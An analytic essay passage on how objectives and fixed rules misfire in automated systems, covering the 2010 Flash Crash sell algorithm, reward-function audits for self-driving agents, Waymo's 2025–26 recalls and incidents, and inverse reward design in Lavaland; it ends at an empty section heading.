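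At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that this safeguard acts when stop orders (instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level) could push the price beyond a preset range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could occur until an auction set a new starting price. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

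The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were climbing rapidly.

### How selling can raise its own target

A simple calculation shows how such a rule can feed on itself. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for 6 May. Suppose that other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the original sale. If one minute's volume is V, the next minute's is

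10,000 + 0.09mV.

If m stays constant, volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09m). With m = 2, this is about 12,200 contracts a minute, and the algorithm needs about 69 minutes to sell 75,000. With m = 8, volume rises from 10,000 to 17,200, then 22,384, and settles at about 35,700. The algorithm's sales rise from 900 a minute to about 3,200, and it finishes in about 26 minutes, even though no more people want to own the contracts than when m = 2.

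Once m exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, volume cannot settle and grows until the order runs out. An algorithm following 20% of volume would reach that point at m = 5. A percentage that is safe on one day can therefore be unsafe on another, depending on how often other traders resell what they buy, which the rule does not measure.

Published models contain similar loops. In *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*, market makers who buy futures from a 9% algorithm protect themselves by selling shares, and part of that selling returns to the futures market as new volume. In *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017), traders keep speeding up their buying or selling only because they had already begun to trade faster, and the resulting crashes can occur at high or low volume. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*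 (2018) simulates a distressed seller and defines a crash as a price fall of more than 5% in five minutes. Whether a crash occurred depended critically on the seller's percentage limit and also on how often it placed orders, so the 9% figure alone doesn't determine how dangerous such an order is.

These models show that the loop is possible, but not how much of the volume on 6 May came from it. The exchange's figures suggest that only part of it did. Volume between 2:40 and 2:45 was about 35,000 contracts a minute higher than between 2:30 and 2:35, and the fund sold an average of about 2,700 a minute before the halt. Each of its contracts would have had to change hands about 13 times to explain the whole increase. High-frequency traders did only about a third of the trading between 2:41 and 2:44, so other people's orders probably supplied much of the rest.

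### The dispute over the cause

Months before the regulators' report, Waddell & Reed defended itself in a statement as a "bona fide hedger" and one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day (CNNMoney, 2010). After the report, CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It added that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and made more than half of its sales as the market rallied.

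The 1.3% figure is weak evidence because it compares 20 minutes of selling with a whole day of trading. The point about the rally is correct but does not contradict the regulators, who themselves reported that the fund sold 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts after the halt. The 5% figure is a stronger challenge to their account because it is well below the algorithm's 9% target. But it measures the fund's influence as a share of volume, which the fast traders were inflating by trading with one another.

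A comparison of net sales avoids that problem. Between 2:32 and 2:45, net sellers among longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts, while net buyers among them bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts were more than the gap of 30,000. By this measure the sale looks much larger than 5%, though the market might not have balanced without it, since fewer investors would have bought at higher prices.

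The market-data firm Nanex disputed the regulators' description of the algorithm. Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records. According to the investment magazine aiCIO, Nanex concluded that the algorithm traded so as to avoid moving the market and stopped completely when prices fell sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and resold them in bursts of 2,000 or more. Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* reported that the algorithm belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, and that people close to the trade said it had handled much larger orders without trouble. The regulators had counted only two E-mini sales at least as large as the 6 May order in the previous 12 months, so most of those larger orders must have been older or in other markets. A CFTC spokesman said investigators had interviewed both the fund and the broker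 and were confident of their description.

Part of Nanex's case fits the other evidence. After the halt, the algorithm sold about 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, or roughly 7,000 a minute, well above 9% of the volume in the exchange's figures. One explanation is that it had placed many limit orders, which sell only at a stated price or better. These would have gone unfilled while prices fell and been filled when prices rose. But Nanex seems to have been wrong to claim, as *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) records, that the algorithm never took liquidity, meaning that it only waited for buyers to come to it. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's own trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

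Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on a breakdown in trading between markets. When E-minis become cheap compared with the shares in the index, traders normally buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads the selling pressure across both markets. If they stop, a large seller has only the buyers in its own market, and the sale becomes extremely costly. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Trading firms told the regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares as prices fell, which is in some tension with this explanation.

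High-frequency traders, who received much of the public blame, may have been trading just as they did every day. Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified every account to compare trading on 6 May with the previous three days. The relationship between price changes and high-frequency traders' holdings did not change during the crash, although it did for slower market makers. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund had to sell.

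In 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders. They alleged that he was "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they are filled, to mislead other traders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders moved prices that afternoon.

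Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of the E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond, to examine whether Sarao's orders had caused the crash. Sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied, but only at prices far above the market. On the days they sampled, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the market price had little or no relationship with later price movements. They therefore thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, although they could not rule out that some algorithms had reacted to his orders.

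The regulators attributed the crash to a large sale executed badly in an already nervous market. The data were consistent with this explanation but did not prove it, and a simulation built on it shows only that such a sale could cause a crash. However, a comparison with 9 August 2011 suggests that frantic trading in a falling market is not enough to cause one. The exchange handled a record number of messages that day, and prices followed a similar path over the same hour, but they did not suddenly collapse.

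### What holds on every account

Both the fund's critics and its defenders agree that trading volume determined how fast the algorithm sold. CME Group, which defended the sale, described following 9% of volume as a way of adapting to liquidity, and said the order finished in 20 minutes because volume was high. On 6 May volume rose as liquidity declined, so volume failed as a proxy for liquidity whether the fund, Sarao or the fast traders started the fall in prices. If Nanex is right, the way the algorithm placed orders made the failure less severe, but its sales target still rose as buyers left.

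Whether the algorithm helped to create the misleading signal depends on whether the regulators' account is correct. If its sales set off the hot-potato trading, it was partly responding to volume it had caused. If the trading had another source, the algorithm was following a bad indicator that it had done little to distort. A seller who tests such a rule on past data could miss the feedback between sales and volume, because the recorded volumes would not respond to the simulated sales.

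A rule that set the selling speed by the value of waiting buy orders would have slowed sharply on 6 May, but other traders can manipulate that measure too. A spoofer who wanted the algorithm to sell faster could place large buy orders and cancel them before anyone traded with them. Taking price and time into account as well, as the fund had done in its earlier sale, makes the seller less dependent on any one measure. But a slower sale leaves the fund without its hedge for longer, which matters most when prices are falling.

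### Limits around an unchanged rule

None of the market-wide safeguards in force on 6 May took effect, because they required a fall of at least 10%. Within weeks the SEC and the exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The trial covered the S&P 500 from June 2010 and was extended to the Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds in September. The regulators also considered "limit up/limit down" rules, which block trades outside a price band but allow trading inside it, and US exchanges later adopted them.

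These measures constrain an algorithm without changing its objective, like the maximum speed in an airliner's flight computer. The five-second halt in E-mini trading worked the same way. The algorithm resumed selling afterwards, and the market absorbed another 40,000 contracts because buyers had returned. A 10% threshold like the one for shares would not have stopped trading, since the E-mini fell only about 5% in the minutes before the halt.

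The halt may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund began to run late at about the time the crash started. Shortly after the halt, when the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labeled as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again, though the rush of trading could equally have caused the delays.

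Limits can also fail when conditions change. Many firms that normally bought and sold shares on demand had systems that paused automatically after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening. A pause at one firm does little harm, but on 6 May many firms paused or withdrew at about the same time. Sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the current price when they do not want to trade, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Halts on a single exchange had a similar weakness. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, but orders moved to other venues, where the price reached one cent. The new circuit breakers therefore stop trading in a share on all venues at once.

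Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, raised the possibility of going further and capping how much a trader could sell and how quickly. He expected banks and hedge funds to dislike the idea. Such a cap would have slowed the fund's sale directly, but sellers and their brokers could still have chosen to track trading volume.

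## Reward weights and fixed rules in self-driving cars

Like an airliner's flight computer, a self-driving car has to balance progress against other considerations, but it has more of them, and some are hard to quantify. Its designers have to decide how much delay to accept for a smoother ride and how much crash risk to accept to complete a trip. Researchers who train driving agents in simulators publish their reward functions, so outsiders can check the weights, but companies that run driverless taxis do not, so outsiders have to rely on what the cars do and what the companies tell regulators.

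### How a driving reward adds up

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) lists what a driving reward might measure: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Designers usually give each quantity a weight and add up the results at every time step, which is often a tenth of a second long.

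One example comes from CARLA, an open simulator of town driving introduced in 2017. The preprint of the same article, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), gives the reward as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Here Δd is the distance gained along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo, which cover rule-keeping, are the changes in the share of the car that is over the sidewalk and in the oncoming lane. On this description, the penalty for mounting the sidewalk completely equals the reward for 2 metres of progress, while the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres. The formula has no term for comfort, whereas LeTS-Drive, a program for driving among pedestrians, has one that deducts 0.1 whenever the car changes speed.

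The quantities are hard to define even before anyone assigns them weights. If progress means the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second taxi. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, which have no common unit. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car stops safely, and a collision count doesn't measure that fear.

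### An audit of nineteen papers

Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They found 19 and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five in the table has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

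| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for driving habits instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A worse trip scores above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking at unacceptable crash rates | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Learned bad behaviour that earns points | No catastrophic case; one racing agent kept to the middle of the track |
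| Missing quantities | An outcome people care about has no term | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means adding or deducting points as hints, usually to speed up learning. For example, one reward deducted points for changing lanes. This penalty is reasonable on an empty road, but it also discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues closely examined used shaping, and none of them mentioned such a guarantee.

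For the preference check, the auditors compared a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, since a collision appeared impossible in the tenth task. The car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine. One of those seven rewards came from a racing video game, and the auditors say it should not be held to real-world safety standards.

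### The indifference test

A reward function can score a crash lower than parking and still give driving a higher expected score than parking when the crash risk is far too high. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the crash risk at which driving and parking have the same expected score.

Suppose a safe trip scores +10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −10. If the probability of a crash is q, driving has an expected score of

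10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q.

This is above zero whenever q is below one half, so an agent that maximizes expected score will set off even if it expects to crash on 49% of its trips. In general, if a safe trip scores S points more than parking and a crash scores L points less than parking, driving wins whenever q is below S/(S + L). To lower that limit to one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would have to score a crash at −99,990, about ten thousand times the −10 that seemed a natural counterpart to +10.

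The next table shows how five of the published rewards score on the test. The scores are estimates from the preprint, based partly on assumed details such as trip length.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe trip | Driving wins if crash risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Always wins |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | Always wins |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | Always wins |
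| Junction with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |

The preprint lists the LeTS-Drive crash score as −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and only the second figure agrees with its result. In the roundabout task, the car loses 10 points for a collision and earns 4.9 points for every tenth of a second at its best speed, so about a fifth of a second at that speed offsets a crash.

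The LeTS-Drive reward is the strictest of the nine. Its trips are only about 40 metres long, so a limit of 3.8% means that driving outscores parking for any car that covers more than about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would still outscore parking at a crash rate 2,000 times as high as that. The comparison is rough, since the human figures count only crashes reported to the police and a simulator may count every bump, but minor bumps are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

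A practical argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it will learn not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but think designers should change the training rather than the objective. Designers could set the true crash penalty at a level people would accept, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the agent improves. They could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

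### How a bad weight passes its tests

All nine rewards score a safe trip above a crash, so an agent that can avoid crashes will still tend to learn to do so. In an easy simulator it may drive well, and the designers will see nothing wrong with the weights.

Suppose an agent scores +10 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing. In a simulator with light traffic and clear weather, it crashes on 1% of its trips, so driving is worth 9.8 points on average. For a second agent with a crash penalty of 500 instead of 10, driving is worth 4.9. Both agents drive, so a test in this simulator would not reveal the difference between them. In thick fog, where the crash risk is 30%, driving is worth +4 to the first agent and −143 to the second, so the first drives and the second stays parked.

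The length of the road can matter as much as the weather. If a reward function gives 1 point per metre and deducts 100 for a crash, crashing halfway along a 100-metre test track scores −50, which is worse than the 0 for staying parked. Crashing halfway along a 1 km route scores +400, which is better than staying parked. With the same weights, the formula passes the preference check on the short track but fails it on the long route.

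Some simulators end the trip at the first collision, which also makes a weak collision penalty harder to notice. In the CARLA task, a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route loses about 500 points of further progress, and this loss accounts for nearly all of the deterrent against crashing. Most of that deterrent would disappear if someone used the same reward where a car could hit something and drive on.

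Trial-and-error design makes such surprises more likely. All eight teams that described their process wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the trained agent behaved well. The resulting reward function suits the roads, traffic and learning algorithm the designers used, but its effects elsewhere are unknown. Knox and colleagues found no research on how this practice affects the finished agents.

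### From published rewards to deployed cars

The ten rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the audit shows how researchers worked then, not how the software in today's robotaxis works. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again found that driving researchers paid too little attention to designing the reward. The review adds that the same limitations apply to the objective functions of conventional driving software, in which separate modules handle perception and planning. It also points out that good driving depends on region, weather and road type, which makes any single set of weights suspect.

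One proposal in the audit is to express every term in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one expected death at $11.6 million. If a completed trip is worth $10 and death is the only risk, driving is better than parking only when the risk is below about one death in 1.16 million trips. This threshold is far stricter than that of any audited reward. However, prices go out of date, as they did with the cost index.

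For 2025 and 2026, the best public evidence about priorities in deployed self-driving cars comes from recall reports. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. When it finds a safety defect, it must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even if the fix is only a software update.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that could drive past stopped school buses. The company had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The rule makes sense when a city bus is pulling out from a stop, but it can conflict with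 the need to stay stopped for a school bus because children may be crossing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update worked, because most of the violations came after the company said it had installed it.

A May 2026 recall concerned the risk that Waymo's cars, on faster roads, would slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross (NHTSA, 2026). The sensors had detected the water, so the fault lay partly in how the cars responded.

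These filings describe priorities in words, without weights, and Waymo's objective function is not public. Waymo's engineers may have written the priorities as weights in a cost function or as an order of rules, or a neural network may have learned them from examples. The events of the following year therefore show that fixed rules did not suit the conditions, but do not prove that a reward was wrong.

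### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, 130,000 customers at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city, and many of Waymo's approximately 1,000 cars there stopped in the street or at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

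Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. But a car sometimes sends a request to the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

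The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach the staff at all. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Either problem would leave a car that depends on an answer from a person stopped in the road.

### When the whole fleet asks for help

For a single car, the confirmation check is worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds and may prevent a crash. But the delay it causes depends on how many other cars are using it at the same moment.

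An example with invented numbers shows how sharply waiting times can rise as a fleet grows. Suppose that a moving car reaches a dark junction every two minutes and sends a request at one in ten of them, or once every 20 minutes, and that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. A fleet of 100 cars sends about 5 requests a minute, and the staff answer each one almost at once. A fleet of 800 cars sends about 40 a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer.

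With 1,000 cars, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and a queue builds up until only 800 cars are still moving. Those 800 send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 200 are stopped at junctions, where they wait an average of five minutes each. Unless the company hires more staff, each car it adds beyond 800 leaves one more car obstructing a junction. With 2,000 cars, 800 would still be moving and 1,200 would be stopped, for an average of half an hour each.

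On an ordinary day, a company can staff for the average number of cars that need help, because one car's difficulty has little to do with another's. A blackout gives every car the same difficulty at the same time, and a test with one car, or even a hundred, would not have revealed this problem. Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, when trading firms' automatic pauses removed most of the buyers at once, even though each pause was prudent for the firm that made it.

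Some of the stationary robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car independently.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should lead to fewer requests, but it also removes some of the human checks. Whether that is wise depends on how often those checks had been preventing mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

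### Koopman's and Cummings's criticism

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout episode "a shot across the bow", the Cyprus Mail reported. He argued that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to NHTSA, said the federal government should regulate the work of the remote staff who help when the software fails, and require a backup for catastrophic failures.

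Both wanted companies to face further permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size is the right variable to watch in the invented example above, since the same cars with the same software cope when there are 800 of them and clog the streets when there are 2,000. But a fixed threshold would be crude, because the number of cars matters relative to the number of people available to help them.

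Waymo replied that the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and that it was now adapting the procedure to its current scale. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Waymo thereby conceded much of the criticism. It had kept a rule from when its fleet was small as the fleet expanded, and began changing it only after a citywide failure.

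### The Fourth of July jam

The next large failure came after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, when departing cars filled the roads in and around the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo referred to "several" affected vehicles and blamed extreme congestion. It told Gazetteer SF, in *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, that unplanned road closures had contributed. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that clearing the cars took several hours.

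SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos stopped behind a disabled Waymo at a junction. The human drivers further back slowly realized that none of the Waymos was going to move and overtook them one by one. The robotaxis were waiting behind a car that could not move. Waiting behind a stationary car is usually correct, because that car is usually waiting for something too.

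The dead batteries resemble the case of the spacecraft that lost power before it could brake. None of these reports explains whether Waymo's software plans around a car's remaining charge. It may do so but have failed to predict an hours-long jam, which would be an error in its model of the world rather than in its objective. In either case, the changes that followed the December blackout would have helped little, because they dealt with power cuts and the July problem was traffic.

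### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars in Arizona and California repeatedly drove past ramp-closure signs or between cones into lanes that road crews had closed. The company paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

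In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that a car might enter a construction zone at speed by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or by failing to recognize the zone. Better perception would fix a failure to recognize the zone. It might not help if the car recognized the zone and entered anyway to avoid another danger, because the fault would then be in how the car balanced the two hazards. This second case is the closest the public record comes to a faulty weight in a deployed car, but "prioritizing" could also describe a hand-written rule.

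The cars returned to freeways in July after a software update that did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight of them entered closed lanes, including three that drove into a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that the patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, usually so a crew can clear the road ahead. He had never heard of the practice when he first encountered one, but he understood that he should stay behind the police.

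On 6 November Waymo also restricted where its cars could drive, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove into a coned-off area on 9 November. A partial restriction like this requires somebody to know where the closures are, and roadworks can appear at short notice. A ban on all freeways is much easier to apply because the freeways are on the map.

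On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways without a human driver until the company could show that it had corrected the faults. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news story, reports that the DMV had gained the power to impose such targeted restrictions only in April. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but its cars continued to operate on ordinary streets.

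Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. An independent analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

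Both sides can be right, because an average crash rate mainly reflects the ordinary conditions in which the cars spend most of their time. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so eleven incursions in about six weeks is roughly one per 250,000 trips, too few to affect the average. But most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. Waymo has not published the share of closures that its cars entered, which is the figure that matters to a road worker.

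### Junctions directed by hand

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One dealt with closed lanes, and the company was still working on a permanent repair. The other followed a crash in May and dealt with junctions where police officers direct traffic by hand.

In that crash, the car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that the software did not reliably keep following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo said this was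 the only collision it had linked to the fault, and it finished updating the cars on 6 November.

A heavier penalty for disobeying the police would probably not have prevented the crash. If the software drops the instruction once the officer is out of sight, the penalty has no effect, as with the spacecraft's battery. The software has to remember the signal, and it also needs a rule for when to stop obeying it so that the car doesn't keep blocking the junction after the officer has left.

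## A reward written for one terrain and used in another

When a Waymo car meets a situation its rules do not cover, engineers learn of the gap afterwards and change the software. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to allow for such gaps in advance. The robot keeps a model of the conditions its designer had in mind and works out which parts of its reward those conditions could have tested. The paper tried the idea in a grid world called Lavaland.

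### Why a literal planner crosses the lava

A robot in Lavaland moves one cell at a time towards a target. Its designer, Alice, wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for those two terrains and checks it on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then runs on a map where 5% of the cells are lava. Alice would want the robot to avoid lava, but she never thought to give lava a value.

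Her reward is a weighted sum of the number of cells of each terrain along a route. Suppose the weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and lava has no term, so its weight is effectively 0. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) On the new map, a straight route to the target crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. Both routes end at the target, so the reward for reaching it doesn't affect the choice.

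The straight route scores −2 and the detour scores −8, so the robot drives through the lava. Lava is the only ground on the map without a penalty.

### The written reward as evidence

Alice chose her reward because it produced good behaviour on her map. Many other rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, including some that penalise lava heavily, so her choice gives the robot no reason to prefer any one of them. Inverse reward design turns this argument into a calculation.

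Let u be the reward Alice wrote and w a candidate for the reward she intended. On the design map, u makes the robot behave in a certain way, and S(u, w) is the average score of that behaviour under w. The method assumes that Alice writes u with probability

P(u | w) = exp(βS(u, w)) / Z(w).

The number β expresses how good a designer she is. At 0 she picks a reward at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of exp(βS(u′, w)) over every reward u′ she could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate once the robot has seen u:

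P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) P(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave the candidate beforehand, and P(w | u) is the posterior.

Suppose the design map offers two routes, one around a lawn over six cells of dirt and one across it over two cells of dirt and two of grass. Alice's weights give −6 for going around and −8 for crossing, so the robot goes around. Suppose also that the weight she intended for grass was either −3, as written, or −1, which would make grass no worse than dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, let β be 1 and let Alice choose between just two rewards, one that always sends the robot around and one that always sends it across.

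If the intended weight is −3, the probability that Alice writes the reward that sends the robot around is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 88%. If the intended weight is −1, crossing the lawn would score −4, and the probability is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%. A robot that began with equal probabilities for the two candidates should now assign a probability of 88% to −3.

The intended weight on lava has three candidates: −10 if lava is harmful, 0 if it is harmless and +10 if it is valuable. No route on the design map contains lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect any score. S and Z are therefore the same for all three candidates, and the candidates' probabilities don't change.

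| Intended weight on lava | Grass −3 | Grass −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 29% | 4% | 33% |
| 0 | 29% | 4% | 33% |
| +10 | 29% | 4% | 33% |
| Total | 88% | 12% | 100% |

Trusting Alice more would not change the robot's uncertainty about lava, although setting β to 3 would make it 99.8% sure about grass.

### The term that is hard to compute

In this example, the robot learned about grass only through Z. The route around the lawn contains no grass, so it scores −6 under both candidates. The candidates differ only in the score they give the alternative, and Z is the part of the formula that includes the alternative.

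Z is also what makes the method expensive. Alice could have written a vast or infinite number of rewards, and for each one the robot must plan a route on the design map before it can calculate a score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible written rewards, plans a route for each and adds up the results. The other adds up over routes instead of rewards:

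Z(w) ≈ (sum of exp(score under w) over all routes)^β.

This second formula comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what Alice's reward would make it do on the design map, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations. Alice's reward affects the result only through the behaviour it produces on her map. With two routes and β at 1, this gives the same 88% as before.

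### Planning for the worst candidate

The posterior alone does not determine which route the robot should take. The next table gives each route's score on the new map under each candidate reward for lava.

| Intended weight on lava | Straight across | Around |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −22 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +10 | 18 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst | −22 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average score still crosses the lava. With a weighted sum, the average score equals the score under the average weight, which is 0 here, so the robot acts as if that weight were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot risk-averse. It samples candidate weights from the posterior and takes the route whose worst score is highest, which here is the detour.

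The researchers compared having the robot find the worst candidate reward for a route as a whole with having it find the worst candidate at each step separately. Working step by step is more pessimistic, since different candidates can apply to different cells, but it did much better in a preliminary test. They suspected that sampling was the reason. To judge a whole route properly, the sample must contain a single candidate that has the worst value for every kind of cell, and a small sample may not.

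Worst-case planning also depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose every plan lasts eight steps, with spare steps spent at the target. The software now records "free of lava" instead of "lava", and the three candidate weights stay the same. The straight route has six lava-free steps and the detour has eight. The three candidates produce the same set of score differences between the routes as before, but the worst score is now −62 for the straight route and −88 for the detour, so the robot drives through the lava.

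The remedy is to score each plan relative to a reference. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is unsure. In the preliminary test, the reference that worked best was the behaviour expected on the design map. With that reference, the detour in the example scores −2 under every candidate and the straight route scores −16 at worst, so the robot again takes the detour. The researchers thought this reference worked well because the two maps were similar, and that the right choice would depend on the situation.

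### The Lavaland experiments

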